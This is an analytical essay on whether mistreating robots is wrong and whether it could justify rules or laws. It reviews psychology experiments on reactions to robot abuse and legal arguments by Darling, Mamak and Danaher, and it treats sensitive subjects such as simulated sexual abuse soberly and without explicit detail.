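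*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that repeated the robot study, with 429 and 677 online participants. Everyone read about a robot called George and a scientist called Dr Richardson. In half of the stories, Richardson regularly oils George's circuits, and in the other half he stabs a scalpel into its sensors. The stories also varied in whether George could detect and show emotions.

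The effect appeared in both experiments, but it was small. In the second, participants who read about a version of George that shows emotions rated its capacity for pain at 2.73 out of 7 when Richardson stabbed it and 2.14 when he oiled it. Both figures are well below the midpoint of 4, so most people still denied that the robot could feel pain, but a little less firmly when Richardson stabbed it.

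The claim that harm also *dehumanises* the robot is less secure. Participants rated 18 other mental capacities, such as feeling fear and making plans, and overall the stabbing made no detectable difference to these ratings. Wieringa and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate two opposing effects:

1. Stabbing made George seem slightly more able to feel pain, and people who attributed more pain to it also attributed more of a mind in general.
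2. Among people who gave the same rating for pain, those who had read about the stabbing attributed slightly less of a mind.

In the second experiment, these effects were +0.20 and −0.21 points on the seven-point scale, so they cancelled out. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may deny a victim's mind to justify the harm, as many meat-eaters do with animals. But the participants hadn't harmed George, so they had little to justify. Another suggestion is that they reacted automatically and then reminded themselves that George was a machine. This seems more plausible, though the experiments didn't test it. It is also uncertain how well the two effects were separated, because the researchers controlled who read about the stabbing but not how much pain each reader attributed to George. Anything else that leads people to give high pain ratings could distort both figures.

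### What the same participants thought of the scientist

Participants also rated Richardson himself on 16 statements, such as whether he tries to help others. The average of these ratings measures how "prosocial" he seems. The table gives partial eta squared, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in each rating that each change to the story accounts for. Each cell shows the figure from the first experiment, then the figure from the second.

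| Change to the story | Robot's capacity for pain | Scientist's prosociality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richardson stabs George instead of oiling it | 1%, 2% | 36%, 22% |
| George can detect and show emotions | 8%, 14% | Under 1%, 2% |

Readers' opinion of Richardson depended heavily on what he did and hardly at all on the emotional abilities of the robot, George, while the reverse was true of their opinion of George. George's emotional abilities also made no clear difference to how wrong the stabbing seemed. Much like Sparrow, these readers were apparently willing to condemn a man for hurting a robot without first deciding whether it could feel.

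No version of the story has Richardson simply leave George alone, so part of the gap in his reputation may be credit for the oiling. In the first experiment he stabs George out of envy of its creator, and envy is a fault whether or not he acts on it. The second experiment is closer to the man at home, since Richardson built George himself and stabs it because its upkeep bores him. But the story also stresses that he knows he is harming the robot, so we can't tell how readers would judge a man who is certain that his robot feels nothing.

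### Helping a robot

Perhaps we need a beneficiary to make sense of kindness, just as we may need a victim to make sense of cruelty. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this with 129 people, half of them aged 20 or under, who read a story in Japanese about a relative's housework robot that breaks down. In the story, someone either repairs the robot or just moves it to the next room. Half of the participants imagined doing this themselves, and the rest imagined watching the relative do it.

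People who imagined repairing the robot thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than people who imagined moving it did. Among people who imagined watching, the repair made no difference. The effect therefore seems to depend on being the helper, and the study found no sign that observers see more of a mind in a robot because someone is kind to it. The effect is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the evidence was weaker for feelings in general than for pleasure alone (p = 0.087).

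Tanibe and colleagues then asked participants how reluctant they would be to throw the robot away while it still worked, and how reluctant they would be to hit it with a bat. Imagining the repair made people more reluctant to throw the robot away, but not detectably more reluctant to hit it, perhaps because most of them already didn't want to.

Looking after a robot dog, as Lila's owner did, might be part of what leads an owner to think it enjoys the attention. Nobody in these experiments imagined doing the harm, so we don't know whether the man with the bat sees more or less of a mind in his dog after beating it.

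### Robots with different bodies

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) both report how people reacted to videos of robot abuse. Both papers have 201 participants, including 107 men and 93 women, with the same mean age of 43.60 and the same average anger ratings. They almost certainly describe the same experiment, so we should count it once.

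Each participant watched one of three real videos, lasting about 35 seconds. Afterwards they rated how human the robot seemed and how angry and guilty they had felt.

| Robot | What the people in the video do | Humanness | Anger | Guilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider-like | Tear off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged | Laugh at it, kick it and push it over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
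| Humanoid | Laugh at it, kick it and push it over | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Both of the more humanlike robots made people angrier than the spider robot did. Software that read participants' expressions through their webcams also detected the most anger in those watching the two-legged robot. People found this robot the eeriest of the three, so eeriness doesn't seem to stop people from getting angry on a robot's behalf.

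Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' bodies. This is plausible, since other studies have found more empathy for humanlike robots, but the videos also differ in what the people do. Someone who methodically removes a spider robot's legs could be testing how well it copes, and several viewers assumed he was, whereas someone who laughs while kicking a robot over seems to be enjoying himself. If viewers object to enjoyment, as Sparrow does, they would be angrier about the second and third videos even if all three robots had the same body. To isolate the effect of the body, researchers would have to show the same people doing the same thing to each robot.

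Participants also explained their reactions in writing. Many who saw the spider said that morality was irrelevant because the robot was a machine. One found the treatment acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it". Those who saw the other robots commented more often on the people in the video. One worried about carry-over, asking, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Another thought it wrong to "get enjoyment out of harming something that can't harm you back", which is very close to Sparrow's argument.

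The 2026 paper also divides participants by how much more weight they give to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. Its summary says that people at the lower end judged the abuser's character, while people at the higher end thought about the future. But in its results, people at the higher end who saw a humanlike robot also criticised the abuser's character, and did so more strongly. The comments are good evidence that some people reason about character without being asked to, but they don't show how many do. The 2025 paper calls the third robot humanoid when describing the videos but four-legged when reporting the comments, so we can't put much weight on its finding that viewers compared this robot to an animal.

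### A test of Sparrow's asymmetry

If most people share Sparrow's view that we can show real vice towards robots but not real virtue, they should condemn cruelty to a robot more than they praise equal kindness. In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first experiment to test this.

The researchers wrote 40 short stories at ten levels of moral permissibility, from appalling to admirable, and revised them over several rounds of testing. At level 1, a man rapes a humanoid robot that cries and resists. At level 2, a woman trips a cleaning robot and laughs. At level 8, a woman shares her umbrella with a robot that mustn't get wet, and at level 10, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

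The researchers assigned each of 146 American participants to one level. Each participant read four stories, one for each cardinal virtue (prudence, justice, courage and temperance). Participants rated the person in every story on all four virtues, using six statements per virtue and a scale from 1 to 10. They then rated how permissible the behaviour was and how much blame or praise it deserved.

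If people judge kindness and cruelty symmetrically, a graph of virtue against permissibility should fall as far on the cruel side as it rises on the kind side. If they judge as Sparrow does, it should drop steeply on the cruel side and flatten out on the kind side. Wang and colleagues found that a cubic curve, which can bend twice, fitted best for all four virtues. They call this curve symmetrical and conclude that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

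The type of curve doesn't establish this, because every cubic is symmetrical about some point, and that point needn't lie halfway between cruelty and kindness. Other results in the study support it better. A curve with a single bend could capture the pattern that Sparrow's view predicts, but it fitted hardly any better than a straight line. For courage, the straight line accounted for 48.9% of the variation in the ratings, the single-bend curve for 49.2%, and the cubic for 54.5%. The published averages also support it. Across all four virtues, people in the level 1 stories scored about 3.1 and people in the level 10 stories about 7.9, each about 2.4 points from the midpoint.

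The average reached 8.0 at level 7, where in one story a woman congratulates a robot for beating her in a dance game, and was no higher at level 10. This is more favourable to Sparrow, as it may mean that extra kindness to a robot earns no extra credit. But participants may have avoided the top of the scale or thought it reckless to enter a fire for a robot's arm, and only about 15 people read the stories at each level.

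#### What the test measured

The permissibility ratings were unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions agree, was only 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. This makes any curve based on those ratings uncertain. The ratings of the four virtues agreed so closely that participants seem to have judged the person as good or bad overall instead of judging each virtue separately. Kindness was not one of the four virtues, and some of the statements, such as whether the person sets challenging goals, have little to do with how anyone treats a robot.

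Many of the stories also involve harm or benefit to people. In one of the worst, a doctor treats both patients and robots as disposable research subjects. In one of the best, a man publishes his research on robot repair for everyone to use. Sparrow could praise him because people benefit from his work. A fairer test would use stories like Sparrow's own, in which a woman pats her robot dog and takes it for walks, and nobody else gains anything.

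Wieringa and colleagues' second experiment gives a little evidence for the other side. Readers rated the scientist who oiled George as more prosocial if George could show emotions (3.40 out of 5) than if it couldn't (3.06). George's ability to show emotions made no detectable difference to how they rated the scientist who stabbed it. This roughly fits Sparrow's view that kindness requires someone who can benefit, but cruelty doesn't require someone who can suffer. However, the researchers hadn't predicted the result, and it didn't appear in their first experiment.

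Even a perfect experiment would test only part of Sparrow's position, because he also claims that we *ought* to judge asymmetrically. If everyone admired the woman who pats her robot dog, he could reply that they were mistaking a show of kindness for actual kindness. Coeckelbergh, who thinks that we should praise kindness to robots more, couldn't prove his view by showing that most people share it either. But the result does weaken any appeal to what people already think, including Sparrow's remark that many of his audiences share his intuitions.

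### What videos and stories leave out

Researchers use videos and stories partly because few of them could afford to set fire to a house or destroy expensive robots, as Wang and colleagues point out. But people may react differently to a robot in the same room. Bartneck and Keijsers cite an analysis of earlier studies that found stronger responses to physical robots than to virtual ones, and also other studies that found no difference.

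Readers of a written story can also be told a motive that an observer would have to work out. They learn that Dr Richardson is envious or bored, whereas someone who saw him with the scalpel might take him for an engineer doing a test. Viewers of a video have to guess the motive, so two people who give different ratings may be imagining different motives.

None of these experiments kept the act the same while varying what the person enjoyed or believed, which is the most important gap for the case of the man at home. Researchers could vary both in four versions of one story about a man who beats his robot dog. He either enjoys its cries or hits it for some practical reason, and he believes either that it can feel or that it can't. Participants would rate the dog and the man separately. If they judge as Sparrow does, the man's enjoyment should count heavily against him even when he is sure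 the dog feels nothing.

### Why common opinion settles neither question

*From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) distinguishes whether a robot can be a moral patient from whether it should be one and whether people *perceive* it as one. Banks studied perception by asking 442 Americans to describe how people might treat a robot well or badly. Participants could easily imagine people benefiting robots or making them suffer, with examples ranging from damaging a robot's body to worshipping it as a god. But people can describe how a robot might suffer without evidence that it does.

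The harm-made mind effect is a more specific reason not to rely on observers' opinions about the robot. Readers thought George was more capable of pain if Richardson stabbed it, but whether George can feel pain depends on how it works, and stabbing it doesn't give it new abilities. The stabbing is at best weak evidence that George can feel pain, even if people rarely torment things that can't be hurt. The man at home knows that the dog he beats is a machine, so his beating it is no evidence that it can feel pain.

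Opinions about the person deserve a little more weight. If hardly anyone saw anything wrong in Sparrow's cases, he would need a different starting point, but the comments on the abuse videos suggest that he doesn't. Still, a survey can't refute critics such as Kershnar, who already know that many people disapprove of enjoying imaginary cruelty and think the disapproval is a mistake.

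## When disapproval justifies a rule or a law

Even if psychologists ran the missing experiment and found that nearly everyone condemned the man for enjoying his robot dog's cries, it wouldn't follow that anyone may stop him. We rightly think less of people for being spiteful, vain or envious, but few of us want the police to get involved. A man who writes hateful letters to his sister and keeps them in a drawer shows a vice, but we would still be alarmed if the government searched the drawer.

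Part of the trouble with a law against beating robots at home is practical. To enforce it, the authorities would have to find out what people do in private. Courts would also struggle to recognise the offence. If cruelty depends on what a person enjoys, as Sparrow thinks, a court would have to decide whether someone kicked a robot for pleasure or to test it, perhaps with evidence from only one evening.

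Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2017), assumes that conduct must be wrong before the criminal law may forbid it, but he doesn't assume that wrongness is enough. Most people seem to think it isn't, since they consider it wrong to betray a friend's secret but don't want it to be a crime. Less formal rules need less justification. A nursing home can tell visitors not to torment its robot cat, and a visitor who dislikes the rule can stay away, whereas someone who mistreats a robot at home can't opt out of the criminal law.

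### Grounds that existing laws already use

Writers on robots often look to existing law for guidance. Harris and Anthis found 34 publications that relied mainly on legal precedent, which was more than they found for any single moral theory. The table pairs five possible grounds for a ban with laws that seem to be based on them.

| Ground for the ban | An existing law that seems to use it | What a similar law about robots would cover |
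| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to the victim | Animal welfare laws | Robots that can suffer, whatever they look like and whoever owns them |
| Damage to property | Laws against smashing a neighbour's car | Other people's robots, lifelike or not |
| Later harm to people | Laws against driving while drunk | Treatment of robots that makes people more dangerous to others |
| Offence to witnesses | Polish rules against indecent acts in public | Violence towards lifelike robots where others can see it |
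| Immorality itself | The law against possessing extreme pornography in England and Wales | Seriously immoral treatment of robots, even in private |

The last pairing is the least certain. Danaher cites research suggesting that moral disapproval helped motivate the pornography law, but a legislature can have several motives.

### Harm to the robot

If the man's dog could feel pain, we could easily justify a law. Danaher assumes for the sake of his argument that robots can't be harmed, but says any robot with moral status should have the legal protection that goes with it. Animal welfare law offers a model, since it binds owners as well as strangers. Flattery notes that such laws usually assume animals are sentient, citing the American act of 1966 and the British act of 2006.

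A law of this kind would depend on what a robot feels, regardless of how it looks, so it would allow the man in Sparrow's story to beat the unfeeling robot dog.

The case is more difficult when a robot only might suffer. Mill's demand for good reason to believe that someone is doing harm applies here, because other people would be stopping the man. A legislature might require a realistic possibility of suffering, as Birch does. A recorded yelp wouldn't meet even this modest standard. If a robot did meet it, the legislature might then consider what people would lose under each restriction. Owners would lose almost nothing if they couldn't beat such robots for fun, but if engineers couldn't run balance tests, care robots might fall on patients.

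### Damage to property

If the young woman in Brisbane dented the robot dog she kicked, its owner could complain under ordinary property law. Nobody can make that complaint about the man at home, because he owns his robot dog.

Flattery gives two reasons for thinking that property law doesn't make special protection for lifelike robots redundant. First, property law protects owners from loss, whereas the protection he discusses would keep people from becoming readier to mistreat each other. Second, property law lets owners do as they like with what they own. You can't lawfully smash your neighbour's car windows, but you can smash your own, whereas a law based on carry-over from robots to people would forbid you to assault even your own robot.

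Both replies are correct, but they show only that property law serves a different purpose. Whether a separate rule or law is needed depends on what mistreating robots does to people.

### Later harm to people, and Darling's proposal

Kate Darling brought legal protection for robots into discussion with *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), which explores whether our habit of projecting emotions onto robots could lead the law to give robotic companions limited protection, much as it protects animals from abuse. She defines a social robot as one that has a body, acts autonomously and communicates with people on a social level. *Silicon Rights* (2012), a blog post about the paper, reproduces a summary in which she calls her analysis descriptive and says that such laws could fit into the present legal system if society demanded them. She considers it too early for lawyers to debate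 robots with humanlike thoughts or emotions, so her proposal doesn't depend on whether a robot feels anything.

Darling defends protecting robots partly with Kant's argument that cruelty carries over to people, but she also appeals to what the public wants. Gavaghan and King, in *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots*, quote her as saying that lawmakers should turn the desire to protect robots into law "as soon as the majority calls for it". If beating robots made people dangerous, we might need a law even if most people were indifferent to the beatings. But if majority demand were enough to justify a law, no such danger would be necessary.

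Majority demand alone is a poor reason to ban something, because majorities have often wanted to forbid things that were none of their business. Gavaghan and King trace the debate from Mill through the Wolfenden Report. In 1957 that report recommended that Britain decriminalize private homosexual acts between consenting men, although many people then found such acts disgusting. The man with the bat can fairly ask for a better reason than that most people disapprove of him.

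Later harm is a better reason, since even strict liberals let the law prevent harm to others. Flattery considers the objection that this reason would justify far too much, because if we banned everything that makes people more likely to treat others badly, we would have to ban a third drink and stressful jobs such as policing. He replies that the argument applies mainly to very lifelike robots, so it gives us no reason to ban either. He adds that deciding how much morality to turn into law is difficult for everybody, not only for people who worry about robots.

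His reply limits which robots the law would cover, but it isn't a reason to forbid beating them while still allowing the third drink. To justify that difference, we have to compare the risk with what people would lose under the restriction. We already do this with alcohol. Adults may drink but may not drive afterwards, because driving drunk is very dangerous and taking a taxi is a small sacrifice. Policing may harden some officers, but we need police. Nobody has much need to beat a robot dog, so a fairly small risk could justify some restriction.

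Suppose again that regular beatings lead one more owner in every 1,000 to injure a person or an animal each year. A ban that everyone obeyed would restrict 1,000 owners to stop one of them a year from causing such an injury. Many people would accept this because the other 999 would lose so little. But nobody has tested whether mistreating robots has any such effect, and inspectors would have to bother many owners who had never hit a robot.

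Gavaghan and King mention another risk, separate from habit formation. If people are allowed to attack robots, someone might attack a human they mistake for a robot. This could justify a rule about very humanlike robots in places where people might confuse them with humans. It gives no reason to stop a man from attacking his own robot dog at home, because he knows it is a robot.

### Offence to witnesses, and Mamak's limit

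If the man took his robot dog to the park and beat it in front of families, many would find it horrible to watch, even if they knew the dog was a machine. Gavaghan and King cite Joel Feinberg, who argued that offence sometimes justifies a ban even though it falls short of harm. They stress that such laws protect people from having to see the behaviour. A neighbour's distress at the mere idea that the man beats his robot indoors isn't enough to justify a ban.

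Kamil Mamak has proposed a law that stays within this limit. He argues that violence against robots in public is contrary to public morality, and that the state can ban it for the sake of humans, not robots. He compares it to drinking or being naked in public, which aren't bad in themselves but are unwelcome in some places. His model is Polish law, which treats such behaviour as a petty offence. An offender would get a reprimand or a fine, but no criminal record.

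The ban would cover intentional violence towards robots that look like people or animals, whatever is inside them. It has a practical advantage over a law about social robots, because a passer-by can see whether a robot looks like a dog but may not know what it is for. The ban would not protect a character on a screen or a robot that looks like a stone, and performers could still attack robots as part of their art.

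One objection is that instead of punishing people who upset others by mistreating robots, we should teach the public that robots don't suffer. Mamak answers that this wouldn't remove the distress, because people feel for robots even when they know that robots have no inner life. Gavaghan and King are more hopeful about changing people's feelings. They think we will need to learn to tell living beings from imitations emotionally as well as intellectually, because companies can exploit our sympathy. If we succeed, fewer people will be offended and there will be less reason for the ban. They also fear that legal rules would blur the difference between beings with a real claim on us and machines that only seem to have one.

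That danger seems small for a rule like the one on public drinking, which doesn't lead people to think that bottles have rights. But Mamak accepts that his law might lead people to take robots more seriously as moral patients, since laws sometimes change what people think is right.

A more awkward objection to a ban based on appearance concerns the robots people are likely to meet in the street. Sparrow suggests that some hostility towards robots in shared spaces may be a sign of a healthy democracy. Under the ban, a protester who kicked a dog-shaped police robot would commit an offence even if the kick left no mark. The police would also have a reason to buy robots that look like animals. Lawmakers could exempt police robots, but then people could no longer tell by looking which robots the law protected.

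This proposal would not punish a man who is violent towards a robot at home. Flattery quotes Mamak as saying that private violence against robots "should not be banned". But an engineer who kicks a robot dog in the park to test its balance might be fined, even if he doesn't enjoy it. These results would be strange if the law were meant to punish cruelty, but they make sense if it is meant to protect families in the park.

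### Legal moralism, and Danaher's argument

Legal moralism is the view that the law may forbid some acts because they are immoral, even if they neither harm nor offend anyone else. If the man's dog feels nothing and the beatings affect nobody but him, this is the only one of the five grounds that could justify stopping him.

Danaher uses it to argue about robots that people might use to act out rape or child sexual abuse. He sets aside any effect on how users later treat real people, and reasons as follows:

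1. The criminal law may regulate some morally wrong conduct even if that conduct does no harm to others.
2. Acting out rape or child sexual abuse with a robot is wrong in a way that brings it within the scope of the law.
3. So the criminal law may regulate it.

He offers this argument tentatively and accepts that other considerations could outweigh it. He also says he has a lot of sympathy with liberals who reject its first premise.

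#### Whether the law may protect character

Danaher supports the first premise with two theories that he describes but doesn't fully defend. Steven Wall argues that if the law may protect people's well-being, it may also protect their character, because people can't live well without self-respect, which depends on good moral habits. Antony Duff holds that the law should deal with public wrongs, meaning immoral acts that call for a collective response and deserve public condemnation. He thinks hate speech and extreme pornography can be public wrongs.

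Wall's theory seems to threaten people's freedom to shape their own moral lives. Wall replies that a law can make an option harder to choose without removing it, and that someone with a compulsion may gain control over his life when he loses an option. He also denies that the law can be neutral, since a decision not to legislate also affects people's moral lives. These replies may answer the charge that his view leaves no room for freedom, but his inference from character to well-being is doubtful, because a complacent bully can believe in the worth of his life as firmly as anyone else.

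A better argument for the first premise comes from Danny Scoccia, whom Danaher cites. Scoccia argues that liberals who want to ban desecrating corpses can't consistently reject legal moralism. A corpse can't suffer, and the desecrator may act alone and unseen. Liberals can reply that the dead person once had wishes about her body, or that her relatives would be distressed if they found out. Neither reply works for the man's robot dog, so a liberal could protect corpses without having to protect the robot.

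#### What makes the acts wrong

Danaher begins with an easy case, in which the user mistakes the robot for a real person. English law already punishes some attempts that could never have succeeded. The courts convicted a man named Shivpuri of an attempted drugs offence, although the powder he was carrying turned out to be harmless vegetable matter. By the same reasoning, someone who beat a robot dog believing it was real might be guilty of attempted animal cruelty. The man at home knows his dog is a robot, so even if he thought it could feel pain, he wouldn't be attempting an existing crime unless the law already protected robots.

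Danaher argues that users who know what they are doing either want to commit the real crime or are insensitive to what their act means in a society where sexual violence has helped to keep women down. He takes the second idea from Stephanie Patridge, who wrote about similar scenes in video games. He thinks it applies more strongly to robots, because the user acts with his own body rather than through a character on a screen.

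He also cites an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table or hit someone's knee with a fake hammer, although they knew they would do no damage. He infers that people who enjoy acting out abuse must have faulty moral intuitions or have suppressed sound ones. But people can have good reasons to overcome this reluctance. A car-safety engineer who crashes child-sized dummies into a wall all day has presumably overcome it, and that is no defect in her. Enjoyment is a better sign of a defect than lack of reluctance, as Sparrow would expect.

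Gavaghan and King object that the human visitors in *Westworld* would say cruelty is wrong because it has a victim, and that their own acts have none. If even pretending is wrong, we also need to ask whether it is wrong to enjoy shooting friends at paintball. Danaher can answer that paintball doesn't make light of how society has treated any group. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits his argument to acts that do make light of such treatment.

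Danaher's narrower argument seems to fit Sparrow's example of the owner who beats only his black robot butler. It fits the man with the robot dog much less well, because Danaher restricts it to humanlike robots and warns that his claims about social meaning may not hold for robots that look like animals. Wall's theory could be used to justify forbidding the man from beating the dog, but it would equally justify searching the drawer of hateful letters. Legal moralism can therefore justify banning what he does at home only in a form that most people would find far too intrusive.

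#### What evidence about later effects would change

Danaher then asks how his argument would change if using these robots did affect real crime. Even his liberal opponents could support a ban if it made abuse more likely. If it made abuse less likely, he thinks the benefit would clearly outweigh the moral objection, and he wants researchers to study that possibility carefully.

*Sexual rights, child rights, and the ethics of prevention* (2025), a commentary in the journal Child Abuse & Neglect, supports researchers who doubt that people attracted to children pose less risk if they use childlike dolls. Cuvalo and Wekerle point to the lack of empirical evidence for this benefit and add that other abuse material has tended to strengthen such desires. This is a good reply to the claim that the dolls protect children. It is weaker evidence that the dolls lead to abuse, because the findings are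 about different material.

Danaher thinks the case for banning robots that simulate rape may even become stronger if the evidence about their effects stays unclear. He draws on Leslie Green's view that law can improve a society's attitudes, including its attitudes to sexual consent, and argues that we shouldn't risk making them worse. But if we don't know whether the robots encourage or prevent abuse, a ban might also remove something that prevents it. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour a ban, which has to rest on the moral objection or on some reason to think the robots are more likely to cause harm than prevent it.

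The same reasoning applies to the man at home. If beating the robot kept him from beating real dogs, a ban might improve his character, but it would also lead him to beat animals that can suffer.

### One ban, several reasons

Flattery points out that a community of strict Kantians who thought animals had no moral status could still have passed laws against cruelty to animals. People can support the same rule for different reasons, and they may not notice that their reasons differ until somebody asks what the rule covers.

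Suppose four members of a town council vote to ban beating robot dogs. One thinks the dogs might suffer, another that their owners will become callous, a third that the beatings are horrible to watch, and the last that beating them is simply immoral. They will disagree about almost every detail of the ban.

| Question about the ban | The dogs might suffer | Owners will become callous | It is horrible to watch | It is immoral |
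| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it apply at home? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it cover a dog that certainly feels nothing but yelps convincingly? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover a dog that suffers in silence? | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps | Only if the owner suspects that it suffers |
| What would make the ban pointless? | Good evidence that robot dogs feel nothing | Good evidence that the beatings don't carry over | People no longer minding | A convincing argument that the beatings are harmless play |

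The man at home would be best off if the third councillor drafted the ban and the council wrote down its reason for it. Without a written reason, a court would have to guess whether the ban applies in his living room.

Bans on childlike sex dolls raise the same issue. If good evidence showed that the dolls reduced abuse, a legislature that only wanted to prevent abuse should drop its ban, but one that thought their use inherently wrong might keep it. Danaher would call keeping it a mistake. His argument would need some adapting to cover dolls, because he defines a sex robot as something that looks human, can move, and can sense and respond to its surroundings, and many dolls only look human.

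A company might let its chatbot end conversations with abusive users. If the purpose is to spare the chatbot possible suffering, the company should worry about every conversation that might distress the chatbot, even when a researcher insults it in a harmless experiment. If the purpose is to discourage rudeness, it may be better for the chatbot to stay and object. If the company cares most about the user's safety, it shouldn't let the chatbot abandon someone who is abusive because he is in despair. A rule meant to stop people from becoming dependent on humanlike chatbots wouldn't have much to do with abuse, since polite users can become dependent too.

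When nobody gives a reason for a protection, we can't tell how far it extends. Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen in 2017. Flattery says that if the country takes this seriously, Sophia presumably has all the rights of a human citizen. Unless we know why Sophia has them, we can't say whether an identical robot should have them too.

A legislature could also try to rule out one of these reasons in advance by declaring that no AI system is sentient. Courts could then no longer restrict anyone for a robot's own sake, and if the declaration were false, some robots would suffer without legal protection. But Darling's and Mamak's proposals don't assume that robots feel anything, so lawmakers could still adopt either one.
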